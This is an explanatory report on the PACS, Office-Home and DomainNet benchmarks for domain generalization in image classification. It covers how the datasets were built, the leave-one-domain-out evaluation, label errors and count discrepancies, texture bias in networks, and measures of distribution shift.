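# PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet: testing image classifiers across photos, paintings and sketches

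## What is domain generalization, and how is it tested?

PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet are collections of labelled images in which the same classes of object appear in several styles. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of dogs, guitars and houses. Researchers use the three datasets to test image classifiers, which are programs that assign each image to one class from a fixed list. They train a classifier on some of the styles and then count how often it picks the right class for images in a style they left out of training. The branch of machine learning that developed around such tests is called domain generalization.

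The tests are of practical interest because classifiers often fail when conditions change, for instance when a hospital uses a different scanner or a car drives into snow. For the style datasets, this raises the questions of what high accuracy on an unfamiliar style measures and whether it helps predict how a classifier will perform in practical use.

### Domains and distribution shift

Most training methods assume that the training data and the data a model meets later are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of the two. It can drastically reduce accuracy, even among ordinary photographs. *Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), describes an experiment by the computer-vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros. A classifier that detected people was trained on the photo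 collection Caltech101. Its accuracy was 99.6% on that collection and 11.8% on another, LabelMe.

A domain is a group of data collected or produced in the same way, such as all the sketches in PACS or all the images from one hospital. Domains that differ in how objects are depicted, as in PACS, are called style domains in this report. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a domain mathematically as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. This distribution combines P(X), which describes what the inputs look like, with P(Y|X), which describes how labels depend on inputs. Muandet and colleagues assume that P(Y|X) stays stable, or changes smoothly with P(X), while P(X) may vary a great deal. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because otherwise the old domains would hold no information about a new one.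 For PACS, the assumption is that whatever makes a shape a horse in photos and cartoons also makes it a horse in a sketch.

The problem came from medicine. In 2011 Blanchard, Lee and Scott, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, considered how to sort the cells in a patient's blood sample by type. Experts in laboratories do this by hand, and the measurements vary from patient to patient for biological and technical reasons. Blanchard and colleagues wanted to use the sorted samples of earlier patients to label the cells of a new one. They trained on ten patients and tested on 25 others. Their method, which adjusted its predictions to the new patient's unlabelled sample, misclassified 2.29% of the cells, compared with 2.32% for a plain classifier trained on the pooled data of all ten patients.

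### The task in symbols

Suppose a researcher trains a model on *d* source domains, numbered 1 to *d*, and tests it on a target domain, number *d* + 1. Source domain *i* supplies *n*ᵢ examples, each a pair of an image *x* and its label *y*. Domain generalization is the task of finding a predictor *f* with a low error on domain *d* + 1, using only data from domains 1 to *d*.

Domain adaptation is easier, because unlabelled data from domain *d* + 1 is also available during training. For example, a researcher who wants a sketch classifier and has unlabelled sketches can adjust the model until the features it computes from sketches have the same average and spread as those it computes from photos. However, someone must gather data and repeat the procedure for each new domain. Muandet and colleagues preferred domain generalization for diagnosis for this reason, since adaptation would require retraining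 for every patient.

The simplest approach to domain generalization is ordinary training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimization or ERM. It pools all the source data and looks for the predictor with the smallest average error:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell\big(f(x_{ij}),\,y_{ij}\big), \qquad n = n_1 + \dots + n_d$$

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction for an image gets further from its true label. The sum includes the loss for every source image, regardless of its domain. It has no term for the target domain, *d* + 1, so a low value does not guarantee a low loss there.

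*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PACS, writes the objective slightly differently, averaging the loss within each domain and then across domains. The two versions agree when all the domains are the same size, but the PACS domains differ in size. If paintings are the target, sketches make up about half of the remaining images and photos about a fifth. Pooling the images therefore gives sketches more than twice the influence of photos, whereas the version in the PACS paper gives each source domain a third.

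### Pretraining, fine-tuning and linear probing

PACS has only 9,991 images, which is small for an image recognition dataset, and researchers usually start with a network that has been pretrained, meaning trained on a large general dataset before it is trained on the source domains. That general dataset has usually been a version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. The pretrained network, called the backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A small final layer, the head, then uses the features to choose among the classes of the new dataset.

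There are two common ways to train a backbone and head together. The model's prediction is *v*ᵀ*g*(*x*; *B*), where *g* is the backbone, *B* is its weights and *v* is the head. Fine-tuning updates both *B* and *v*, while linear probing keeps *B* fixed and trains only a new head *v* on the backbone's features.

The choice between fine-tuning and linear probing matters more under distribution shift than without it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten datasets with a shift, including DomainNet. On new images from the training distribution, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probing 83%. On the shifted images, fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%.

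Kumar and colleagues explain this using a simplified linear network. Fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that occur in the training images and leaves them at their pretrained values in all other directions. The head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer suits images from other sources, whose features are still partly unchanged. They found that training the head first and then fine-tuning avoids much of the damage, because the backbone needs to change less when the head is already good. On the shifted images, this beat plain fine-tuning by 10 points.

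Kumar and colleagues' finding depends on good pretrained features. In the original PACS experiments, with an older network called AlexNet, Li and colleagues got 67.05% by fine-tuning all the layers and only 62.30% by training just the last one. The gap was under one point when photos were the target and more than seven when sketches were. This pattern fits the condition, because AlexNet had learned from ImageNet and its features probably needed more reworking for drawings than for photographs.

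### Leave-one-domain-out on PACS

The standard procedure, leave-one-domain-out, is to hold out each domain in turn, train on the rest and average the accuracies, so a dataset with four domains gives four tests. To test on sketches, the researcher sets aside some of the photos, paintings and cartoons to check progress and choose settings, and trains a classifier on the others. The classifier then labels the sketches, and the percentage it gets right is the accuracy for that domain. For the next test, the researcher starts again from the pretrained backbone with a different domain held out.

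The table shows this for ordinary training. The image counts come from *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026). The accuracies in the 2017 column come from Li and colleagues, who used AlexNet. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) is the source for the 2020 column. It used a larger network, ResNet-50, and varied the training images by random cropping and colour changes. It also introduced DomainBed, a software suite that runs such tests under uniform conditions.

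| Held-out target | Images in target | Source domains | Images in sources | Accuracy, 2017 (%) | Accuracy, 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 2,048 | cartoon, photo, sketch | 7,943 | 63.30 | 88.1 |
| Cartoon | 2,344 | art painting, photo, sketch | 7,647 | 63.13 | 78.0 |
| Photo | 1,670 | art painting, cartoon, sketch | 8,321 | 87.70 | 97.8 |
| Sketch | 3,929 | art painting, cartoon, photo | 6,062 | 54.07 | 79.1 |
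| Mean | | | | 67.05 | 85.7 |

The score for the dataset is the plain mean of the four accuracies. For 2017 that is (63.30 + 63.13 + 87.70 + 54.07) / 4 = 67.05. With *N* domains and an accuracy *A*ᵢ when domain *i* is the target, the general formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

The 67.05% accuracy on PACS is the average for four classifiers, each trained with the same method and tested on a different domain. Every domain has equal weight in this average, whatever its size. Photos are the easiest and smallest domain, and sketches are the hardest and largest, so weighting the 2017 accuracies by number of images lowers the average to about 63.7%. The average also hides differences between domains. In 2020, an average of 85.7% included a near-perfect result on photos and errors on more than a fifth of the cartoons. Zhou and colleagues note that some researchers report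 accuracy on the worst domain instead of the average, though mostly for other kinds of dataset.

The procedure has hardly changed since 2017, though details vary between papers. Li and colleagues kept a tenth of the source images for validation and tested on the whole target domain. DomainBed splits every domain 80 to 20 and uses the larger part for training in the source domains and for the final test in the target domain. *CrossFlowDG* (2026) uses the same average over held-out domains for PACS and Office-Home. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) repeats everything with three random seeds and keeps 20% of each source domain for validation. Confusingly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also use "leave-one-domain-out" for a way of choosing settings, in which one of the source domains serves as the target.

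The target domain is "unseen" only in the sense that it is absent from the source data. Researchers know what it contains and compare their results on it with everyone else's. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call the evaluation of domain generalization contradictory, because measuring progress requires testing on the target domain, but each decision based on such a test leaks some information about that domain into development. They see no complete solution and advise using the test data sparingly.

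### The photo benchmarks that came before

Before PACS, researchers ran these tests on photographs. *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (Saenko, Kulis and colleagues, 2010) introduced the dataset now known as Office-31, which has 4,652 images of 31 kinds of office object, such as staplers, mugs and keyboards. Its three domains differ mainly in the source of the images: product shots from Amazon's website, photos from a high-resolution digital SLR camera, and images from a cheap webcam. The SLR and webcam domains show the same physical objects.

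Saenko and colleagues measured the shift with a simple classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest match in the training set. When trained on Amazon pictures, it was right 33% of the time on other Amazon pictures but 3% of the time on webcam images, about the same as guessing among 31 categories. Accuracy fell much less, from 31% to 25%, when moving from the SLR camera to the webcam. The researchers designed the dataset for domain adaptation, and in their main experiments the methods also had three labelled images per category from the target domain.

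VLCS takes its domains from four existing photo collections: PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. It has 10,729 images in five classes (bird, car, chair, dog and person), and its usual reference is *Unbiased Metric Learning* (Fang, Xu and Rockmore, 2013). The shift between domains comes from the habits of the people who assembled each collection. Scenes range from urban to rural, for example, and particular viewpoints are more common in some collections. Torralba and Efros's person detector failed because of the same kind of difference.

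Pretrained networks made these benchmarks much easier. On VLCS, Li and colleagues found that ordinary training with a fine-tuned AlexNet averaged 72.02%, while the best earlier domain generalization method they compared had reached 68.60%. Their own specialised method scored 72.11%, only 0.09 points above ordinary training. They concluded that photo-only domains were too similar to drive research forward, and proposed domains that differ in style as a harder test. They also argued that the problem matters in practice for art and sketches because such images are scarce.

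"Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization", which introduced PACS, compares its difficulty with that of VLCS by measuring how much accuracy a network loses when it trains on the other domains instead of the target domain. The average loss was 10.0 percentage points on VLCS and 20.2 on PACS. This supports the claim that PACS is harder, at least for a network of that generation with ImageNet pretraining. The drop in accuracy cannot show whether PACS poses the same kind of difficulty as images from a new hospital or a new camera.

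## How were PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet built, and what do they contain?

Leave-one-domain-out testing needs the same classes in every domain, which is harder to arrange when the domains differ by style than when they differ by camera. For example, there are many photos of toothbrushes but few paintings of them. PACS avoids this problem by using only seven classes. Office-Home has more classes, but some are very small. DomainNet was built by searching the web on a much larger scale and discarding most of the results.

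### PACS

Li and colleagues assembled PACS from three existing image collections and Google Images. Caltech256 supplied photos of objects, TU-Berlin supplied hand-drawn sketches, and Sketchy, a dataset for matching sketches to photos, supplied both. All the paintings and cartoons came from Google Images, as did some of the photos. They kept only the classes shared by all these sources: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Four are four-legged animals, while the other three look very different from them and from each other. With seven classes, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 14%.

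The 9,991 images include far more sketches than photos, with an average of 561 sketches and 239 photos per class.

Each domain in VLCS, the older photo benchmark, was a single existing collection. PACS instead groups images by style, with photos from three sources and sketches from two. Style and source still overlap, because all the paintings came from Google Images and none of the sketches did. A classifier could in principle learn something about how each source presents objects as well as how each style depicts them.

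Li and colleagues chose the four styles in PACS to range from photos, the least abstract, to sketches, the most abstract. Sketches are the largest domain, even though they justified the dataset partly by the scarcity of sketches. The larger test set gives a more precise accuracy when sketches are the target, but when another style is the target, the supposedly scarce sketches make up a large part of the training data, which is less realistic.

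The PACS paper's short description of the dataset lists the sources and classes but does not explain how Li and colleagues picked images within a class or checked their labels.

### Office-Home

Office-Home also dates from 2017, but Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues built it for research on hashing, which converts each image into a short string of bits so that a computer can store and search large collections efficiently. The network in their paper, *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), learned these codes through domain adaptation from a single source domain. The team considered existing datasets too small for deep networks. Office-31, for example, had 4,110 images by its count (the paper that introduced Office-31 gives 4,652).

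They therefore collected a new dataset with a web crawler, a program that downloads images automatically. According to documentation from Voxel51, a company that makes software for managing image data, the first run searched for about 120 kinds of object and found more than 100,000 images. The researchers then filtered these by hand for quality, size and content. They ended up with about 15,500 images of 65 everyday objects, such as alarm clocks, lamps and laptops, in four domains:

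- Art contains artistic depictions, including paintings, sketches and ornaments.
- Clipart contains pictures from several clip-art websites.
- Product contains images of objects without a background, all from Amazon.
- Real-World contains ordinary photos taken with a regular camera.

The images for Art and Real-World came from sites such as DeviantArt, where artists post their work, and the photo-sharing site Flickr.

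Office-Home's Product and Real-World domains differ mainly in setting, not artistic style. A Product image of a lamp typically shows it alone against a blank background, while a Real-World photo shows it wherever it happened to stand. Venkateswara and colleagues liken Product to the Amazon domain of Office-31. They trained on one domain and adapted to another, for all twelve ordered pairs of domains, and each of the eight methods they compared was most accurate on the two pairs made up of Product and Real-World. In leave-one-domain-out testing, Real-World is among the sources when Product is the target, and vice versa, so only the tests on Art and Clipart involve a style of depiction that is missing from the source data.

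Art in Office-Home includes both paintings and sketches, which PACS keeps apart, so accuracy on it is not comparable with accuracy on art paintings in PACS. Art is also difficult without any shift in style between training and test images. Venkateswara and colleagues trained and tested a simple classifier on images from the same domain, using features from a pretrained network, and it was right 66% of the time on Product, 60% on Real-World, 54% on Clipart and 45% on Art. Some of the errors that classifiers make on Art must therefore come from the variety or small number of its images rather than the change of style.

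Venkateswara and colleagues found it hardest to get enough images of each object in all four domains. The smallest class has 15 images in Art, 23 in Real-World, 38 in Product and 39 in Clipart, and no class has more than 99 in any domain. In a class of 15, one image changes the class's accuracy by almost seven percentage points, which is one reason to be wary of small differences between methods. The images range from a piece of clip art 18 pixels wide to a photo 6,500 pixels wide. Classifiers normally need all images at one size, so the smallest become very blurred when enlarged.

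The published figures for Office-Home have small inconsistencies. The paper gives an average of around 70 images per category, but 15,500 images across 65 classes and four domains average about 60 per class in each domain. *Adaptiope* (Ringwald and Stiefelhagen, 2021) gives the exact total as 15,588, and a copy on the dataset-hosting website Hugging Face has the same number. The person who prepared that copy noticed that the original file list refers to a folder named "Clock", which would make 66 classes. No such folder exists, and "Clock" is probably an earlier name for the class "Alarm-Clock".

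### DomainNet

By 2018, adaptation methods had reached an accuracy of about 90% on Office-31. In *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) were studying adaptation from several source domains at once and wanted a harder and much larger test, so they built DomainNet. DomainNet has 345 classes in six domains: clipart, infograph (infographics that feature the object), painting, quickdraw, real (photos) and sketch.

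For five of the domains, the researchers searched several image search engines for the name of a class plus the name of a domain, such as "aeroplane painting", and collected 1.2 million images. They hired 20 annotators to remove the irrelevant ones, and kept an image only if both annotators assigned to it approved. The work took about 2,500 hours and left 423,500 images, 35% of the original number. If two people looked at every image, they spent less than four seconds on each one on average, which is probably enough to spot an obvious mistake but not to consider a doubtful case.

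The sixth domain, quickdraw, comes from Quick, Draw!, an online game in which people all over the world draw a named object. The game stores each drawing as a series of points with their timing. Peng and colleagues joined the points of each stroke with a smooth curve to turn the drawing into an image. They selected 500 drawings per class, or 172,500 in total.

Every class had to exist in the game, which probably explains some of the stranger ones, such as "zigzag", "square" and "yoga". Peng and colleagues sort the classes into 24 groups, including mammals, furniture, tools, buildings and parts of the body. Some classes are hard even for a person to tell apart, such as "cup", "mug" and "coffee cup", or "truck", "pickup truck" and "van".

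The number of images varies widely outside quickdraw. The original release has 582 photos of toothbrushes but only 11 paintings of them, and 727 sketches of squares but 98 photos. The painting domain has 838 images of nails, more than for most classes. This may be because "nail painting" also means decorating fingernails, although the paper lists "nail" among tools and office supplies.

Low scores on infographics are to be expected even without a shift between training and test domains. When Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet-101, a large pretrained network, on infographics and tested it on other infographics, its accuracy was only 34.5%, compared with 80.1% for the same experiment on photos. The object in an infographic may be a small part of a picture full of text and other objects. The shift matters more for game drawings, where accuracy was 66.8% in the same experiment but only about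 13% for a network trained on just the other five domains.

### How many images does DomainNet have?

The DomainNet paper gives two different totals for the number of images in the dataset. A table comparing DomainNet with older datasets lists 569,010. The text describes 423,500 images from the web and 172,500 drawings, which add up to 596,000, and the counts for each domain in the appendix add up to 596,010. The 569,010 in the table is almost certainly a misprint with two digits swapped.

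A later, cleaned release has 9,435 fewer images. The table below compares its counts, taken from *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), with those in the appendix of the original paper.

| Domain | Original release | Cleaned release | Difference | Mean per class, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 48,837 | 48,129 | 708 | 140 |
| Infograph | 53,201 | 51,605 | 1,596 | 150 |
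| Painting | 75,759 | 72,266 | 3,493 | 209 |
| Quickdraw | 172,500 | 172,500 | 0 | 500 |
| Real | 175,327 | 172,947 | 2,380 | 501 |
| Sketch | 70,386 | 69,128 | 1,258 | 200 |
| Total | 596,010 | 586,575 | 9,435 | |

The painting domain shrank most, by 4.6%, while the number of game drawings stayed the same. The counts don't show what was wrong with the removed images.

The cleaned release is now common. On GitHub, the developers of Dassl, a software toolbox for research on domain shift, ask users to download the cleaned lists that assign images to training and testing. The ready-made version for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, is also the cleaned one, as is a copy on Hugging Face, with 409,832 training images and 176,743 test images. Researchers usually cite the original paper whichever release they use. For instance, *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*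 cites the original paper for the total of 586,575 images, though that figure does not appear there. The releases differ by only 1.6% of the images, so the choice should not change accuracies much, but a fair comparison of methods that differ by a fraction of a point requires the same release.

### Smaller versions of DomainNet

Many results reported for DomainNet use only part of the dataset. *A simple baseline for domain adaptation using rotation prediction* (2019) uses a subset from earlier research, which it calls "standard DomainNet", with 126 classes and four domains: real, clipart, sketch and painting. This subset leaves out infographics and game drawings, the two domains that Peng and colleagues found hardest. The experiments cover seven of the twelve possible pairs of source and target, and give the model one or three labelled images per class from the target domain. The paper also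 describes an "un-curated" version, with all 345 classes in the same four domains, as a realistic supply of unlabelled images.

Accuracy on the smaller version is not comparable with accuracy on the full dataset, even for the same pair of domains. Peng and colleagues tested several adaptation methods on four pairs of domains, increasing the number of classes from 20 to 345. All the methods became less accurate as classes were added, and their ranking changed. In adapting from paintings to photos, Self-Ensembling was the best method with few classes and the worst with more than 150.

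### The three datasets compared

| | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 |
| Original purpose | Domain generalization | Domain adaptation, with hashing | Domain adaptation from several sources |
| Images | 9,991 | 15,588 | 596,010 (original), 586,575 (cleaned) |
| Classes | 7 | 65 | 345 |
| Domains | Photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | Art, Clipart, Product, Real-World | Clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch |
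| Mean images per class and domain | 357 | 60 | 288 (original), 283 (cleaned) |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 14% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Only PACS began as a dataset for domain generalization. Researchers can use Office-Home and DomainNet for the same purpose by withholding images from the target domain during training.

DomainNet is almost 60 times the size of PACS but has fewer images for each class in each domain. Photos and game drawings make up 59% of the cleaned release, so ordinary training depends heavily on these two domains when neither is the target. Office-Home has by far the fewest images per class, which limits what a classifier can learn from a domain and how precisely researchers can measure its accuracy.

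The datasets also use similar domain names for different kinds of images. The sketch domain in PACS contains hand-drawn sketches from two research collections, while the one in DomainNet contains images that a search engine returned for the word "sketch". DomainNet has a second domain of simple line drawings, called quickdraw. Office-Home includes sketches in its Art domain.

Venkateswara and colleagues describe the images they downloaded for Office-Home as public domain, but the licence entry for the dataset's copy on Hugging Face is a fair-use notice. The Hugging Face copy of DomainNet has a notice that some of the material is under copyright.

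### Wrong labels and duplicates

Web searches produce labelling errors, which cause more harm in test data than in training data. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen point out that modern networks can tolerate some wrong labels during training, as long as most are right. But in a test, a classifier that correctly recognises a horse is marked wrong if the label is "car". Leave-one-domain-out testing uses each domain as the test set in turn, so errors in any domain can lower the final average.

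The most detailed audit, by Ringwald and Stiefelhagen, is of Office-31, which is not one of the three style datasets. Among the 2,817 images in its Amazon domain, they found an icon advertising an extended warranty, laptops labelled "backpack", and 71 duplicates (about 2.5% of the domain). Some pictures showed a keyboard, a monitor and speakers together. Each image has only one label, so a classifier gets no credit for naming another object in it. Label definitions also differed between domains. "Desk chair" covered only office chairs in the camera domains but many other seats in the Amazon domain. They replaced 834 images in total, or 30% of the Amazon domain.

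They report similar problems in Office-Home but give no counts. The 30% figure does not apply to Office-Home, because Venkateswara and colleagues filtered their images by hand. But the Product images were also downloaded automatically from the same website, so the same kinds of error are likely.

Cleanlab, which sells software for finding errors in data, says its program found hundreds of issues in Office-Home, including wrong labels in the classes "laptop" and "computer". The claim comes from an advertisement, and an image that the software flags is not necessarily wrong. The example does show that the classes overlap, since a laptop is a computer. If 300 images had errors, that would be about 2% of the dataset, which is more than the gap in accuracy between many competing methods.

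DomainNet has no comparable count of errors, but *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) lists unusual groups of images within individual classes. Some are irrelevant images that got past the annotators, including airplanes in the clip art for "tiger", a basketball among the sketches for "baseball", and cocktails among the sketches for "wine glass". The sketches for "sock" include monkeys, probably because a sock monkey is a popular toy. Other groups on the list are unusual but not wrong, such as clip art of the Eiffel Tower on a black background.

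### Images in the wrong domain

An image can be labelled with the correct class but placed in the wrong domain. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen found that many of the Amazon images in Office-31 show an object in a real-life setting instead of on the usual white background. They call this domain leakage, because a model trained on the product images is also trained on labelled examples that look like the other domains.

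*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorts images from several datasets into three categories by their appearance rather than their domain label. "Natural" images are photos or realistic computer graphics that keep fine textures. "Renditions" are typically sketches, paintings or graphics with flat or simplified textures. "Ambiguous" images combine the two, as in a collage or a photo with large stylised elements, or consist mainly of text. Many of DomainNet's infographics would probably count as ambiguous, even though they are in the right folder.

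DomainNet is especially prone to such mistakes because its search queries included the name of the style. A search for "bucket painting" can return a photo of a painted bucket as well as a watercolour of a bucket. Photos in the painting domain make the test on paintings easier for a classifier trained on photos. They also put labelled photos in the training data when photos are supposed to be the held-out style.

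## What changes between a photo, a painting and a sketch?

A photo of a horse might show a brown coat, shadows under the belly and a field behind. A painting usually keeps the colours and the scene, but brushstrokes replace the fine texture of hair and grass. A cartoon typically reduces the coat to patches of flat colour inside a dark outline, and may exaggerate the head or legs. A PACS sketch has only dark lines on a white background. All four still have a recognisable outline and much the same arrangement of parts, with a long head on a long neck and four legs under the body.

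The older benchmarks contain only photos, so objects mostly keep their texture from one domain to the next. Dogs have fur in all four VLCS collections, so a classifier that recognises them by their fur can do well there but fail on sketches. How much a change of style affects a classifier therefore depends on which cues it uses.

### Texture bias in ImageNet networks

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues compared the cues that people and four ImageNet-trained networks use to recognise objects. The four networks, which include AlexNet and ResNet-50, are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up their features from small patches of the image. The researchers define "texture" as a region with similar statistics throughout, such as a patch of elephant skin, and "shape" as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional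 form, not just its silhouette.

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photos of objects on white backgrounds, all classified correctly by the four networks they tested, and removed one kind of information at a time. Turning the photos grey made almost no difference to people or networks, so the loss of colour alone cannot explain why sketches are hard. On black silhouettes, the networks were far less accurate than people. The gap was even wider on images reduced to their edges, which are the closest of these to the sketches in PACS. However, they point out that the networks had not been trained on such images, and any unfamiliar kind of picture might have caused the same failure.

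They therefore used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images with natural-looking textures whose shape and texture matched different categories. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, so "cat" counts as a decision by shape and "elephant" as a decision by texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

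This texture bias probably comes more from the training data than from the networks' design. Texture is enough to classify many ImageNet images. A modified ResNet-50 whose features each covered only 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the images, compared with 92.9% for the normal version. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a normal ResNet-50 on restyled images, in which texture no longer predicted the class, its predictions matched the shape 81% of the time.

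Texture bias helps explain why sketches were the hardest domain in the original PACS experiments, since sketches lack the texture that the pretrained network relied on most. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 has a stronger texture bias than AlexNet on this test and was still 25 points more accurate on PACS sketches after ordinary training. The two experiments also differed in other ways. Fine-tuning on paintings and cartoons may also teach a network to use shape more, regardless of what it learned from ImageNet.

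### Do newer models rely on texture?

Later researchers have questioned both the test and the conclusion. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much accuracy fell, rather than forcing a choice between two cues. By this measure, CNNs relied mainly on local shape, and modern designs and training methods substantially reduced that reliance. Reliance on local shape could also make sketches hard, because a quick drawing of a horse may keep the overall outline but leave out small details such as the nostrils and hooves.

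The cues that matter also vary by field. Burgert and colleagues found that models for ordinary photos depend most on shape, while those for medical images rely more on colour and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A shift that removes texture would therefore affect some of these models more than others.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that style transfer doesn't control how much of each cue ends up in an image with conflicting cues, and that many of these images are hard for anyone to recognise. When 88 people were asked to identify the shapes and textures, agreement for the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual score, shape bias, also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape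 bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

Their replacement has 6,000 images in 20 categories, half of which people recognise mainly by shape and half by texture. Each test image shows only one cue. A network scores 1 if its first guess is the correct class, 1/2 if its second is, 1/3 if its third is, and so on. Kim and colleagues average these scores for each cue and compute texture's share of the total. For ResNet-50, this share was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

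The two results are compatible, because a network may recognise a clean shape and still classify by texture when shape and texture conflict. PACS sketches contain almost no texture to conflict with the shape, so the newer test is closer to the task of classifying them. Even in that test, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the right class for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images, in categories that Kim and colleagues had chosen to be easy to recognise.

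Larger pretrained models seem to depend more on shape. Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP, which learns from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports similar evidence for transformers, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other directly. A simple classifier used the models' features to separate objects from their backgrounds, and for several models it worked just as well after the researchers randomised the textures.

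Texture bias still persists. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still relied mostly on texture when it conflicted with shape, while networks trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that large models that answer questions about images also remain well below human level at recognising shapes. They did much better on the shapes of familiar objects than on abstract ones, whereas people were nearly perfect on both. Their weakness on abstract shapes should matter little for PACS, whose sketches all show familiar things.

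### The two measures in the PACS paper

Li and colleagues measured the shift in PACS in two ways, one based on features and one on accuracy. For the first, they passed each image through DeCAF, an ImageNet-trained network similar to AlexNet, and averaged the features over all the images in a domain. They then applied the softmax function, which turns the averages into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that they could treat each domain as a probability distribution. With *n* source domains and *m* target domains, the shift is

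$$D_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(D_i^{s}\,\|\,D_j^{t}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Here *D*ᵢˢ and *D*ⱼᵗ are the distributions for a source and a target domain, and the weight λᵢ accounts for differences in the source domains' sizes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows when *P* gives high probability to features that are unlikely under *Q*. In leave-one-domain-out testing, each test has one target, so *m* = 1. The divergence, averaged over all choices of target, was clearly higher for PACS than for VLCS. But averaging features within each domain discards their variety, so two domains could have a divergence of zero even if one contained nearly identical images and the other very diverse ones.

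The second measure is the accuracy lost in moving from within-domain to cross-domain testing, which was the 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS mentioned earlier. If the cross-domain networks are the same as in the main experiments, which averaged 67.05% on PACS and 72.02% on VLCS, then the within-domain accuracies must have been about 87% and 82%. PACS was therefore easier than VLCS within a domain but harder across domains. On the same assumption, the change of domain accounts for about three fifths of the cross-domain errors on PACS and just over a third on VLCS. The loss might be larger with equal amounts of training data, because the cross-domain network trains on three domains and usually has more images to learn from.

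Li and colleagues also found signs of where in a network the styles differ. Their training method let the domains share weights to a different extent in each layer. The first three layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges, were heavily shared, while the last three were much more specific to each domain. In the fifth layer, photos, paintings and cartoons shared more when sketches were left out of training, which fits the view that sketches differ most from the other styles.

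### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A single number for the size of a shift doesn't distinguish between kinds of shift. Sketches lack features that photos have, but a shift can also keep all the features and change which classes they predict. For example, horses might stand on grass in the training photos and on streets in the test photos. *OoD-Bench* (2021), by Ye, Li and colleagues, separates these two kinds of shift.

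Ye and colleagues assume that some features of an image determine its label in every domain, such as the shape of a horse. Other features, which they write as *z*, have no such fixed link to the label. Let *p* be the distribution of the training data and *q* that of the test data, with the same proportion of each class in both. The set *S* contains the values of *z* that occur in only one of the two, and *T* contains those that occur in both. Diversity shift measures the features in *S*:

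$$D_{\text{div}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\int_{S}\big|p(z)-q(z)\big|\,dz$$

Correlation shift measures how far the link between feature and label changes for the features in *T*:

$$D_{\text{cor}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz$$

Both range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset.

For example, suppose the classes are horse and house, with equal numbers of each, and *z* is the background. Half the training images have grass behind the object and half have a street. Horses appear in 90% of the grass images and 10% of the street images. The table shows three possible test sets, and in all of them each type of background is equally common for horses and houses.

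| Test set | Grass | Street | Blank | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| New photos | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mixture | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.3 | 0.25 |

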